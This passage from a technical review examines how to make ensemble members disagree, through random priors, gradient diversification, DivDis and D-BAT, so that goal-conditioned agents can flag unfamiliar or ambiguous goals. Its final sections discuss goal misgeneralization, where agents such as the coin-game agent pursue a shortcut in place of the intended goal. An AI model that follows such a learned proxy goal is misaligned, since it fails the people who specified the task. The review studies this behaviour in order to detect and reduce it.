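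Zhou and colleagues avoid the common starting point by pairing a large image classifier with a much smaller one with a different architecture and its own pretraining. One possible pair has 89 million and 9 million parameters, and the small network needs about 11% as much computation as the large one. The method adds the two networks' scores for each class, with weights chosen on held-out data so that a poor small network has little influence. With 10–20% more computation than the large network alone, the pairs were usually more accurate, and their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

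A small second policy might help a robot in the same way, but the experiments measured the pair's combined confidence, not its disagreement. A weak second policy could disagree with the main one on familiar goals because it is worse at them, so an engineer would need to check how often this caused false alarms.

### Different architectures and objectives

Mixing architectures may help an ensemble avoid a shared inductive bias. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) formed over 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 image classifiers. When the members were equally good, mixed ensembles generally did slightly better than ensembles of one architecture. Choosing stronger members helped far more, and because strong networks make very similar predictions, the best ensembles were not the most diverse.

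This comparison measured the quality of the combined predictions, and someone building a detector might accept slightly worse predictions to get useful disagreement. The stronger reason to doubt mixed architectures is the group's earlier finding that they gave no special advantage on shifted images.

Varying the training objective can create differences unrelated to unfamiliarity. Suppose one critic uses a discount factor of 0.9 and another uses 0.95. For a familiar goal that the robot reliably reaches in ten steps, their correct values are 0.35 and 0.60. The standard deviation is 0.12, well above the earlier alarm threshold of 0.05. Converting both values to steps before comparing them would remove this difference, because both correspond to ten steps.

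It might be more useful to give ensemble members different descriptions of the goal. A critic given coordinates may learn "north corner" while one given images learns "blue mat", and moving the mat would make them disagree. Members trained on different objectives might also learn different interpretations of a goal, as the critic and the policy did in the coin game. Both are plausible ways to reveal ambiguous goals, but the experiments on mixed classifiers do not test them.

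### Random functions that training cannot change

Randomised prior functions give the members a source of disagreement that does not depend on the data. In Osband and colleagues' method, extended here to include a goal, member *k* estimates

Qₖ(s, a, g) = fₖ(s, a, g) + β pₖ(s, a, g).

The network fₖ is trainable, while pₖ, called the prior, is a network with fixed random weights, and β controls its strength. Training adjusts fₖ until the sum fits the data, so fₖ learns to cancel the prior wherever there are data.

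For example, suppose β is 1 and the correct value of a familiar goal is 0.5. Each trainable network starts at zero, and 90% of any correction at the familiar goal carries over to the annex. Three members might then give these values:

| Member | Familiar: prior | Familiar: trained part | Familiar: total | Annex: prior | Annex: trained part | Annex: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
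| 2 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The members agree exactly about the familiar goal, and their standard deviation at the annex is 0.22. In general, if a fraction *c* of the correction carries over from a familiar goal X with value y to another goal x, the total is

Qₖ(x) = c·y + β[pₖ(x) − c·pₖ(X)].

This is the earlier formula for wide networks, with the prior in place of the random starting function. The first term is the same for every member, so all the disagreement comes from the bracketed term.

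The bracket also shows that the method fails when the priors hardly respond to the goal. If each prior has the same value at the annex as at the familiar goal, the totals at the annex become 0.47, 0.44 and 0.49, and their standard deviation falls to 0.02, too low to raise an alarm. The members still have different priors, but the trained parts cancel them almost as well at the annex as at the familiar goal.

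A random prior could easily end up almost ignoring the goal by accident. If the input has 98 numbers for the state and two for the goal, all of similar size, the goal contributes only about 2% of the variance in the first layer of a typical random network. An engineer can check for this before training by changing only the goal and measuring how much each prior's output changes. If the output hardly changes, scaling up the goal's inputs or adding a separate prior for the goal should help.

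*Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2023) replaces purely random priors with prior networks designed to make the initial value functions as different as possible. These priors outperformed random ones on classic control problems and exploration tasks. A similar design could aim for large differences between goals.

### Why priors and noisy data do different jobs

Osband and colleagues prove that the members' spread is exactly right when the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian. In that case, a random prior plus random noise added to each training target produces the same distribution of answers as exact Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for updating beliefs on evidence.

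Random priors and differences in the members' data both matter. Suppose every goal has its own separate value, and the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1. After *n* trips to a goal, the correct variance for its value is 1/(n + 1). If the members have random priors but identical data, the variance across their estimates is only 1/(n + 1)².

| Trips to the goal | Correct variance | Variance with priors alone |
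|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Doubling the prior variance would correct the second row, but the third row needs a tenfold increase, so no single setting works for both. Adding different noise to each member's data corrects both, because the disagreement between members then also reflects uncertainty about how chance affected the recorded outcomes.

In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result. Priors without varied data can do well if the signal-to-noise ratio is similar across inputs, but not if it varies a lot. They also note that members which differ only in their starting weights show no disagreement in ordinary linear regression, since training brings them all to the same solution. In their experiments with neural networks, priors improved predictions about several inputs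 at once, and varying the data could improve them further.

The first row matters most for detecting new goals. A goal with no trips has no outcomes to vary, so the disagreement has to come from the prior. Varying the data mainly improves the scores of goals that already have some data.

### What random priors achieved and what they can miss

Osband and colleagues tested whether priors help an agent explore. In one task, an agent had to choose correctly at every step of a long chain before it received any reward. An agent acting at random would need about 2ᴺ episodes to solve a chain of N steps. Ensembles of 20 members with priors solved chains of up to 60 steps, while ensembles without this kind of prior failed on the longer ones. On a harder version of swinging up a pole on a cart, only the ensemble with priors earned a positive reward. These results show that priors lead an agent to try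 unfamiliar actions, but they do not show that the resulting disagreement separates familiar goals from unfamiliar ones.

With a small β, the cart agent settled on staying still, and with a large β it took longer to learn. In a detector, too large a β could leave disagreement on familiar goals if training ends before the trainable networks have cancelled the priors.

A random prior also contains no information about the possible meanings of a goal. When the robot receives the picture of the mat in its new corner, all the members may still have learned "go to the north corner". The priors can then trigger the detector only if the trainable networks fail to cancel them for the new picture. Even then, the disagreement would be random and would not show the user that the goal had two sensible readings. Priors can also raise disagreement about new goals that the agent would reach easily, so a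 detector that uses them may reject many of those goals.

### Making critics differ around recorded actions

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tried to get more disagreement from fewer critics. They started from SAC-N, which trains every critic towards the ensemble's lowest estimate. SAC-N worked well but sometimes needed hundreds of critics. A critic's gradient with respect to the action describes how its value changes as the action changes slightly. They found that SAC-N did worse when the critics' gradients pointed in similar directions.

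Suppose an action consists of a speed and a turning rate, and two critics assign the same value to a recorded action. If both predict that going faster raises the value equally, they also agree about every nearby action. If one predicts a rise and the other an equal fall, they disagree about changes in speed but agree about changes in turning rate alone. Three critics whose gradients point in evenly spaced directions disagree about any nearby change.

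For a step of size *k* in direction **w**, the variance of the critics' values is approximately

Var[Q(s, a + k**w**)] ≈ k² **w**ᵀ Var(∇ₐQ) **w**.

The group's method, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), therefore adds a penalty to each critic's training loss:

(η / (N − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(∇ₐQᵢ, ∇ₐQⱼ).

The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The group would ideally maximise the variance in the direction where the critics differ least, but that takes a lot of computation. The penalty instead increases the total variance over all directions, which does not guarantee disagreement in each one.

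On tasks with a simulated one-legged robot called the hopper, EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics, while SAC-N needed 200 to 500. On one of these tasks, EDAC used 1.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 5.1 for SAC-N with 500 critics, and trained about 30% faster. Across 18 walking and hopping tasks, the two methods had almost the same average score, 85.2 for EDAC and 84.5 for SAC-N. The penalty made more difference on a task with only 5,000 recorded steps, in which a robot hand manipulates a pen and EDAC scored 52.1 to SAC-N's 9.5.

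While the group was training ten critics without EDAC's penalty, the critics disagreed more about random actions than about actions like those in the dataset, even though they learned from a shared target. EDAC keeps the shared target, so its penalty may make the critics disagree about actions close to a recorded one without passing back uncertainty from a gap in the data further along the route.

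An engineer could replace the action in the penalty with the goal, so that critics disagree about small changes to a familiar goal. Goals written as sentences have no natural small changes. For agents with a fixed list of actions, Chenreddy and Delage compare differences in value between actions instead of gradients, and the engineer could do the same with differences in value between sentence goals.

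The penalty's main weakness is that it applies around every training example, even where the data already determine how value should change. If the robot has data on every square of a corridor, its critics should agree that squares nearer the goal have higher values. Forcing their slopes apart would add error and false alarms. The penalty also acts only near the data, so it does little to ensure that the critics disagree about an annex fifteen squares away.

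### When added diversity does harm

Abe and colleagues tested four penalties and rewards for diversity on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. Encouraging diversity improved accuracy in 73% of the tests with small networks. With large networks, it reduced accuracy in 61% of tests and made no significant difference in another 29%. On a large collection of photographs, encouraging diversity most strongly lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

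Their explanation is that large classifiers are confident and correct about most images, and nothing available during training identifies which test images they will get wrong. If four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.98, they can differ substantially only if at least one becomes less confident. Lowering one to 0.58 reduces the average to 0.88. The members became more diverse mostly on images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly.

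Value functions may suffer less from this problem because they output numbers instead of class probabilities. If the true value is 0.6, estimates of 0.5 and 0.7 still average to 0.6. The group found that large ensembles that predict numbers can benefit from added diversity. But an accurate average is not enough for a detector. The estimates of 0.5 and 0.7 have a standard deviation of 0.1, which would set off a false alarm at a threshold of 0.05.

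Diversity can also make learning harder when every member collects data. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, trained ten agents that took turns playing and learned from one another's experience, so each agent produced only a tenth of its training data. In most of the 55 Atari games, the individual agents did worse than a single agent trained on the same total amount of data. Voting among the ten often made up for the poorer performance, which may be why earlier researchers missed it.

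To find the cause, the group trained pairs of agents on identical batches of data, with one agent producing 90% of the data and the other 10%. The second agent did much worse, and the gap was about as large as the one between single agents and ensemble members. Sharing more layers or using fewer members improved the individual agents but reduced their diversity and the benefit of voting. Keeping the networks separate and training each one to also predict the other members' value functions worked better. This added at most 5% more parameters in Atari games, and on one simulated walking task it cut the performance loss from about 3,000 points to 500.

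A detector can largely avoid this problem. Lin and colleagues say their argument does not apply to methods with several value functions but only one policy. An engineer can let one policy collect all the data and train the ensemble alongside it, as in value disagreement sampling, so the members' differences never affect which data the agent collects.

### Which methods have met goal inputs

Researchers have tested different random starting weights in goal-conditioned agents more often than the other methods. Tarbouriech and colleagues, for example, tested them for choosing practice goals. The clearest evidence on sharing layers comes from the route planner that used images as goals in simulated houses.

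The experiment with door colours is the only relevant test of random priors. Every ensemble in it used priors, so the results do not show how much the priors contributed. Osband and colleagues tested priors on single-task agents, and An and colleagues tested gradient diversification on single-task agents too.

For pretrained backbones, the only evidence from instruction-following robot policies is indirect and comes from Römer and colleagues' experiments with noisy copies. A direct test would compare copies of one pretrained policy with separately pretrained policies on feasible new instructions in familiar scenes.

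## Training members to disagree on unlabelled goals

Resampling, separate networks and random priors all make ensemble members differ, but where they differ is largely left to chance. An engineer can also choose where to encourage disagreement, by training the members on the labelled data as usual and adding a penalty when they agree on a second, unlabelled set of inputs. For the delivery robot, the second set might contain pictures of the blue mat in unusual places. If one member has learned "go to the north corner", the penalty pushes another towards a different interpretation, such as "go to the blue mat".

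### Two penalties for agreement

Two groups published versions of this idea for image classifiers in February 2022. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate the problem with training photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could label them all correctly from the animal or from the background, and only something like a cow in the desert would reveal which it uses. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several heads to minimise

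Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, on the labelled images. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which measures how well one head's answer predicts the other's. An optional third term keeps each head's mix of answers on the unlabelled images close to an expected mix, so that no head gives every image the same label.

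D-BAT, the method of Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after another. The first learns normally. For a yes-or-no question, the second adds this penalty for each unlabelled input x, multiplied by a weight α:

A(x) = −log[ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two members' probabilities of "yes". The bracket is the chance that they would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If the first member is certain of "yes", the penalty is 2.30 when the second gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and 0.11 when it gives 10%.

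The two groups disagree about what diversity means. Lee and colleagues aim for independent answers, because a head that always reversed another's answers would disagree with it completely while using the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues object that mutual information is equally high whether two members always agree or always give opposite answers. Which penalty works better depends on the unlabelled data.

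### Colour and shape with two members

Suppose two classifiers predict whether a marker on the floor matches the robot's goal. In training, every matching marker is a blue square and every other marker is a red circle, so colour and shape indicate a match equally well. The first classifier has learned to classify anything blue as a match. The second could fit the training data with any of four simple rules.

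The table compares each rule with the first classifier on two unlabelled sets. One contains equal numbers of blue circles and red squares, whose colour and shape always conflict. The other contains equal numbers of all four kinds of marker.

| Second member says "yes" to | Agreement, conflicting markers | Mutual information, conflicting markers | Agreement, all four kinds | Mutual information, all four kinds |
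|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything blue | 100% | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit |
| Any square | 0% | 1 bit | 50% | 0 bits |
| Anything blue or square | 50% | 0 bits | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| Only blue squares | 50% | 0 bits | 75% | 0.31 bits |

On the conflicting markers, D-BAT's penalty selects the shape rule because that rule never agrees with the first member. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for two binary features. Minimising mutual information on the same markers selects the wrong rules. The shape rule gets the worst possible score, while the last two rules get a perfect 0 because each gives every marker the same answer. DivDis's third term would penalise those constant answers, but it would not improve the shape rule's score.

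With all four kinds of marker, mutual information selects the shape rule. D-BAT still ranks it above the other three rules, but its penalty now also applies to blue squares and red circles, where the second member must agree with the first to be right.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern with images. D-BAT worked best when the misleading feature always contradicted the true one in the unlabelled set, while DivDis worked best when it did so half the time. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

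### Results on images

One of DivDis's main tests used pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. In training, every water bird appeared on water and every land bird on land, while the unlabelled set contained all four combinations. Each classifier's score was its accuracy on the combination it handled worst. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble. Using a few labels to pick the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, so both members had probably learned to rely on the background.

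DivDis also needs those labels, because nothing in the training data shows which head is right. It requests labels for the images on which its heads disagree most. In a task that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, one label was enough to choose the better head. A robot with an ambiguous goal could choose what to ask its user in the same way.

D-BAT's results show how much the unlabelled data matter. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two ensemble members on three tasks. In the first two tasks, each training image pairs a digit with a second picture. Either part predicts the label during training, but only the second picture predicts it in the test.

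| Task | Standard training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours, images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

For vehicles, about two thirds of the gain disappeared with the "other" unlabelled images, which showed things like frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. All of these figures measure whether one member learned a useful feature, not whether disagreement separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

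### Diversify and Conquer

*Diversify & Conquer* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) applies DivDis to goal-conditioned agents. The agent receives no reward from its environment, only a few examples of desired outcomes, such as positions in a maze. It has to work out which intermediate places to practise reaching.

The method trains classifiers fᵢ(s; g) that take a state and a goal and estimate whether the state matches the goal. They are heads of one network, two by default. For each goal *g*, the training loss has three parts:

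1. Cross-entropy that teaches every head to answer 0 for states the agent has visited.
2. Cross-entropy that teaches every head to answer 1 for *g* itself, plus a little random noise.
3. λ times the mutual information between each pair of heads, on states drawn uniformly from the whole state space.

The uniform draw requires only the lower and upper limits of each coordinate, so nobody needs to know in advance which places the agent can reach. It will include points inside walls.

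The method then averages the N heads:

p(s; g) = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ(s; g).

Suppose the delivery robot has explored the west wing and wants to reach a desk in the east wing. For a square it has visited, the heads might output 0.01 and 0.03, which average 0.02. For a square beside the desk, they might output 0.97 and 0.99, which average 0.98. For a square in an unexplored corridor between the wings, one head might output 0.95 and the other 0.05, and the average of 0.5 marks the corridor as unexplored.

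Practice goals come from states the agent has already visited. The penalty for pairing a visited state *s* with a desired outcome *g* is roughly −log p(s; g), where p is the classifiers' average. A square deep in the west wing with an average of 0.02 has a penalty of 3.9, while one at the edge of the explored area with an average of 0.3 has a penalty of 1.2, so the robot practises reaching the edge. If there are several desired outcomes, a matching algorithm assigns a practice goal to each so as to minimise the total penalty. If the classifiers did not take the goal as an input, every practice goal could end up near the first desired outcome the agent happened to reach. The average also serves as the agent's reward, which rises as the agent moves from explored places towards the goal.

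Cho and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments, using five random seeds. A point moved through three mazes, a four-legged robot walked to distant targets, and a robot arm pushed a peg around an obstacle or lifted it over one. Each environment had two to four separate desired outcomes. The method was the only one of seven that reached these outcomes consistently and quickly, and some of the others never succeeded in some environments. The paper presents success rates as learning curves, not in a table.

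Value disagreement sampling was one of the six methods that lost, but it also had no mechanism for steering towards the desired outcomes and trained with a sparse reward, so the result doesn't show that forced disagreement is better than ordinary disagreement. Replacing the winning method's reward with a sparse one lowered its performance in an environment with complex movement, and removing its practice goals lowered performance in a maze with a complicated layout. Changing its number of heads or λ made little difference except at extreme settings.

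### Turning the classifiers into an alarm

Diversify and Conquer uses disagreement to choose practice goals and shape the reward. It never refuses a goal, and several details would have to change before it could.

If someone sends the robot to the annex, a detector would have to give the heads the annex as the state and some other place as the goal. The heads should agree on 0 if the robot has visited the annex and may disagree if it has not. The more obvious score, disagreement about fᵢ(g; g) with the annex as both state and goal, would not work. The second part of the loss trains every head to output 1 when the state and goal are the same, and by default those goals come from the whole state space. The heads would therefore agree even if the robot had never been near the annex.

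The classifiers would test whether a place is new, not whether the robot can get there from its present position. They don't take the robot's current position as a separate input, so they would miss a new pairing of start and goal, such as the trip from the west wing to the east wing.

The average output is also a poor detector of unfamiliar goals. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 have the same average as two outputs of 0.5, but their standard deviation is 0.45 rather than 0. Two heads might both output 0.5 near a goal that the agent has reached, because some training examples there have the label 1 and others 0.

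The mutual-information penalty doesn't require the heads to disagree about every unfamiliar state. Two independent heads that each output "yes" for half of the states will agree about half of them, and an alarm based on disagreement could miss those. More heads would make such agreement rarer. Two heads that output "no" for every unvisited state would also have no mutual information, and Cho and colleagues leave out DivDis's third term, which discourages this. The success of their practice goals suggests that this didn't happen in their environments, but an alarm would need a direct check that the heads disagree about unfamiliar states.

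### Image classifiers that were tested as detectors

Pagliardini and colleagues made a first attempt at measuring uncertainty on unfamiliar images. They trained four-member ensembles on five classes of photographs, used five other classes as the unlabelled set, and then showed the ensembles images from a different dataset. Ordinary ensembles often gave their preferred class a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles mostly gave theirs a probability below 0.7. On familiar classes, D-BAT's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles. The probabilities were compared only on unfamiliar images, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate.

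Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) report an earlier, more complete test in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*. They start with a trained classifier and an unlabelled mixture of familiar and novel images. They fine-tune three copies of the classifier, giving the entire unlabelled set one arbitrary label for each copy, such as "cat" for the first and "ship" for the second. The copies learn these labels quickly for novel images but more slowly for familiar ones, because many similar images in the training set have the correct label. The researchers stop training when accuracy on held-out familiar images peaks, by which time the copies should disagree mainly about the novel images.

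The table shows AUROC when half the classes in a dataset were familiar and the other half were novel.

| Method | House-number digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble of 5 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Training with unrelated images as known outliers | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| One classifier, training set against unlabelled set | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
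| Ensemble of 3 trained to disagree | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Training the members to disagree helped in all three cases, and it worked better than training one network to tell the two sets apart. The improvement is useful but leaves many errors. At a threshold that caught 95% of the novel CIFAR-10 images, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as novel fell from 61% to 43%.

The ensemble also had a large advantage, because half of its unlabelled set came from the same novel classes as the test. Țifrea and colleagues have in mind a hospital that retrains its detector each week on that week's X-rays, and they consider the method unsuitable for real-time detection. A delivery robot could store the goals it receives and retrain overnight. The detector might then recognise the annex as new on the second day, but the first request to go there would arrive before any retraining.

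### Where unlabelled goals could come from

The ensemble can catch an unfamiliar goal the first time it is requested only if its training included unlabelled goals that resemble it. An engineer can supply such goals when they are coordinates. If the engineer draws goals up to 40 metres north, the members will be trained to disagree about an annex at 35 metres. If the draw stops at 20 metres, where the robot's training goals end, the penalty is never applied to the annex.

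Drawing goals uniformly at random works poorly for images. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and choosing each at random produces coloured static. The members could learn to disagree about static while still agreeing about every real photograph. Pagliardini and colleagues note more generally that D-BAT does not promote diverse features if telling the unlabelled set from the training set is easier than learning a second feature. Small deliberate changes to training images fail for a similar reason, since deep networks are so sensitive to them that members can disagree without learning anything new. Cho and colleagues doubt that their method will scale to images, because it adds random noise to each goal. Random strings of words would probably be no more useful than static.

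Recombining familiar parts is more promising. The proof about colour and shape relies on unlabelled examples in which colour no longer predicts shape. An engineer could paste the blue mat into other corners of the training pictures, or swap "left" and "right" in instructions about which plate should hold which mug. But the engineer has to guess which features might stop occurring together, and one who could list them all might do better to collect a few labelled examples of each.

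The best unlabelled set can also depend on the type of network. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets for the same labelled photographs and used D-BAT to train a simple fully connected network and a convolutional network, a type designed for images. With one set, the fully connected network scored 89.2% and the convolutional network scored 56.7%. With the other, they scored 55.4% and 77.0%. The two types tend to learn different shortcuts, and D-BAT works only if the unlabelled set contradicts the shortcut its first member has learned.

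Adding members did not solve these problems in Benoit and colleagues' tests. With yes-or-no answers, even ten unlabelled examples allow 1,024 labellings, most of which match no sensible reading. The group proves that the members of a large, diverse set can all do no better than guessing. This matters less for an alarm than for accuracy, because an alarm needs members to differ but does not need any of them to be right. It matters more if the robot is supposed to explain the possible readings to its user.

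### Disagreement about harmless goals

Forced disagreement can cause false alarms on familiar goals. A uniform draw over the building will include squares the robot visits every day. In the marker example, suppose the unlabelled set contains blue squares, the first member is certain that they match the goal, and the penalty on them has a weight of α relative to their labels. The second member minimises

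−log p − α log(1 − p),

which gives p = 1/(1 + α). With α = 0.25, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a marker it has seen hundreds of times. The standard deviation of 1 and 0.8 is 0.1, twice the alarm threshold used earlier.

A smaller weight reduces this effect but also makes the second member less likely to learn a different reading of the training data. Pagliardini and colleagues used weights between one millionth and 1, with smaller values for large networks and for unlabelled data close to the training data. They warn that too large a weight can force the second member into errors when the first is right. Țifrea and colleagues used early stopping for the same purpose. Without it, their members also disagreed about familiar images.

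Setting the threshold from held-out familiar goals doesn't prevent false alarms on new goals that the agent could reach. The simulated arm that trained only on targets to its right could also reach those on its left, but members trained to disagree about the left would have raised an alarm. Members of an ordinary ensemble may agree about such goals because they all extrapolate correctly, and penalising agreement discards that information. The engineer could leave these goals out of the unlabelled set, but would first have to know which ones the agent can reach.

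### Features that a shared network has dropped

The heads in DivDis and in Diversify and Conquer share a trunk, so if the trunk leaves out a feature, none of them can use it. The penalty can prevent this by changing the trunk during training, as it did in the bird experiment, but it may not be enough for features that are hard to learn. Lee and colleagues tested images made of four parts, each of which predicted the label in training. With four heads, the best head for each part scored 99% on simple digits, 75% on house numbers, 66% on clothing and 53% on photographs. Guessing scores 50%, and a network trained to use the photographs scored 69%, so the heads hardly used the photographs despite the penalty.

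Adding heads to a finished agent is riskier. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the internal state of an agent trained on the coin game does not represent the coin at all. If so, new heads on top of frozen layers could not learn to follow the coin, whatever penalty was used to train them. D-BAT avoids this shared bottleneck by using separate networks. The order of training may matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained in two successive stages valued a colour or shape more when it appeared in the goals of both stages, and valued the feature that was new in the second stage less.

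### Reward models and agents

Recent ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers, obtain diversity in other ways. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten models independently and uses the variance of their scores. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), eight models together match the fractions of people who preferred each answer, so the models' differences come from labelled disagreement between people. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) is closer to DivDis, with several heads and a loss term that stops them from collapsing to one solution. It trains the heads on labelled comparisons and uses a second loss term to stop a head's scores from drifting up or down as a whole, which would look like disagreement. A critic ensemble trained to disagree might need a similar safeguard.

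*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning, without reward, in levels where the coin had moved. The agent compared these levels with rewarded and unrewarded situations from its training, and it went back for the coin in places where a standard agent got stuck. This is encouraging evidence that unlabelled experience can help an agent recover the intended goal, although this agent had access to the same kind of level it was tested on.

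*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to remove the ambiguity during training instead. Its methods favour training levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that follows a shortcut has high regret on levels that separate the shortcut from the intended goal, so those levels should appear more often. In grid worlds, the methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they did not always find the ideal policy. The methods need a reward for every level, and unlabelled goals have none. They also give the agent no way to recognise an ambiguous goal that training has missed.
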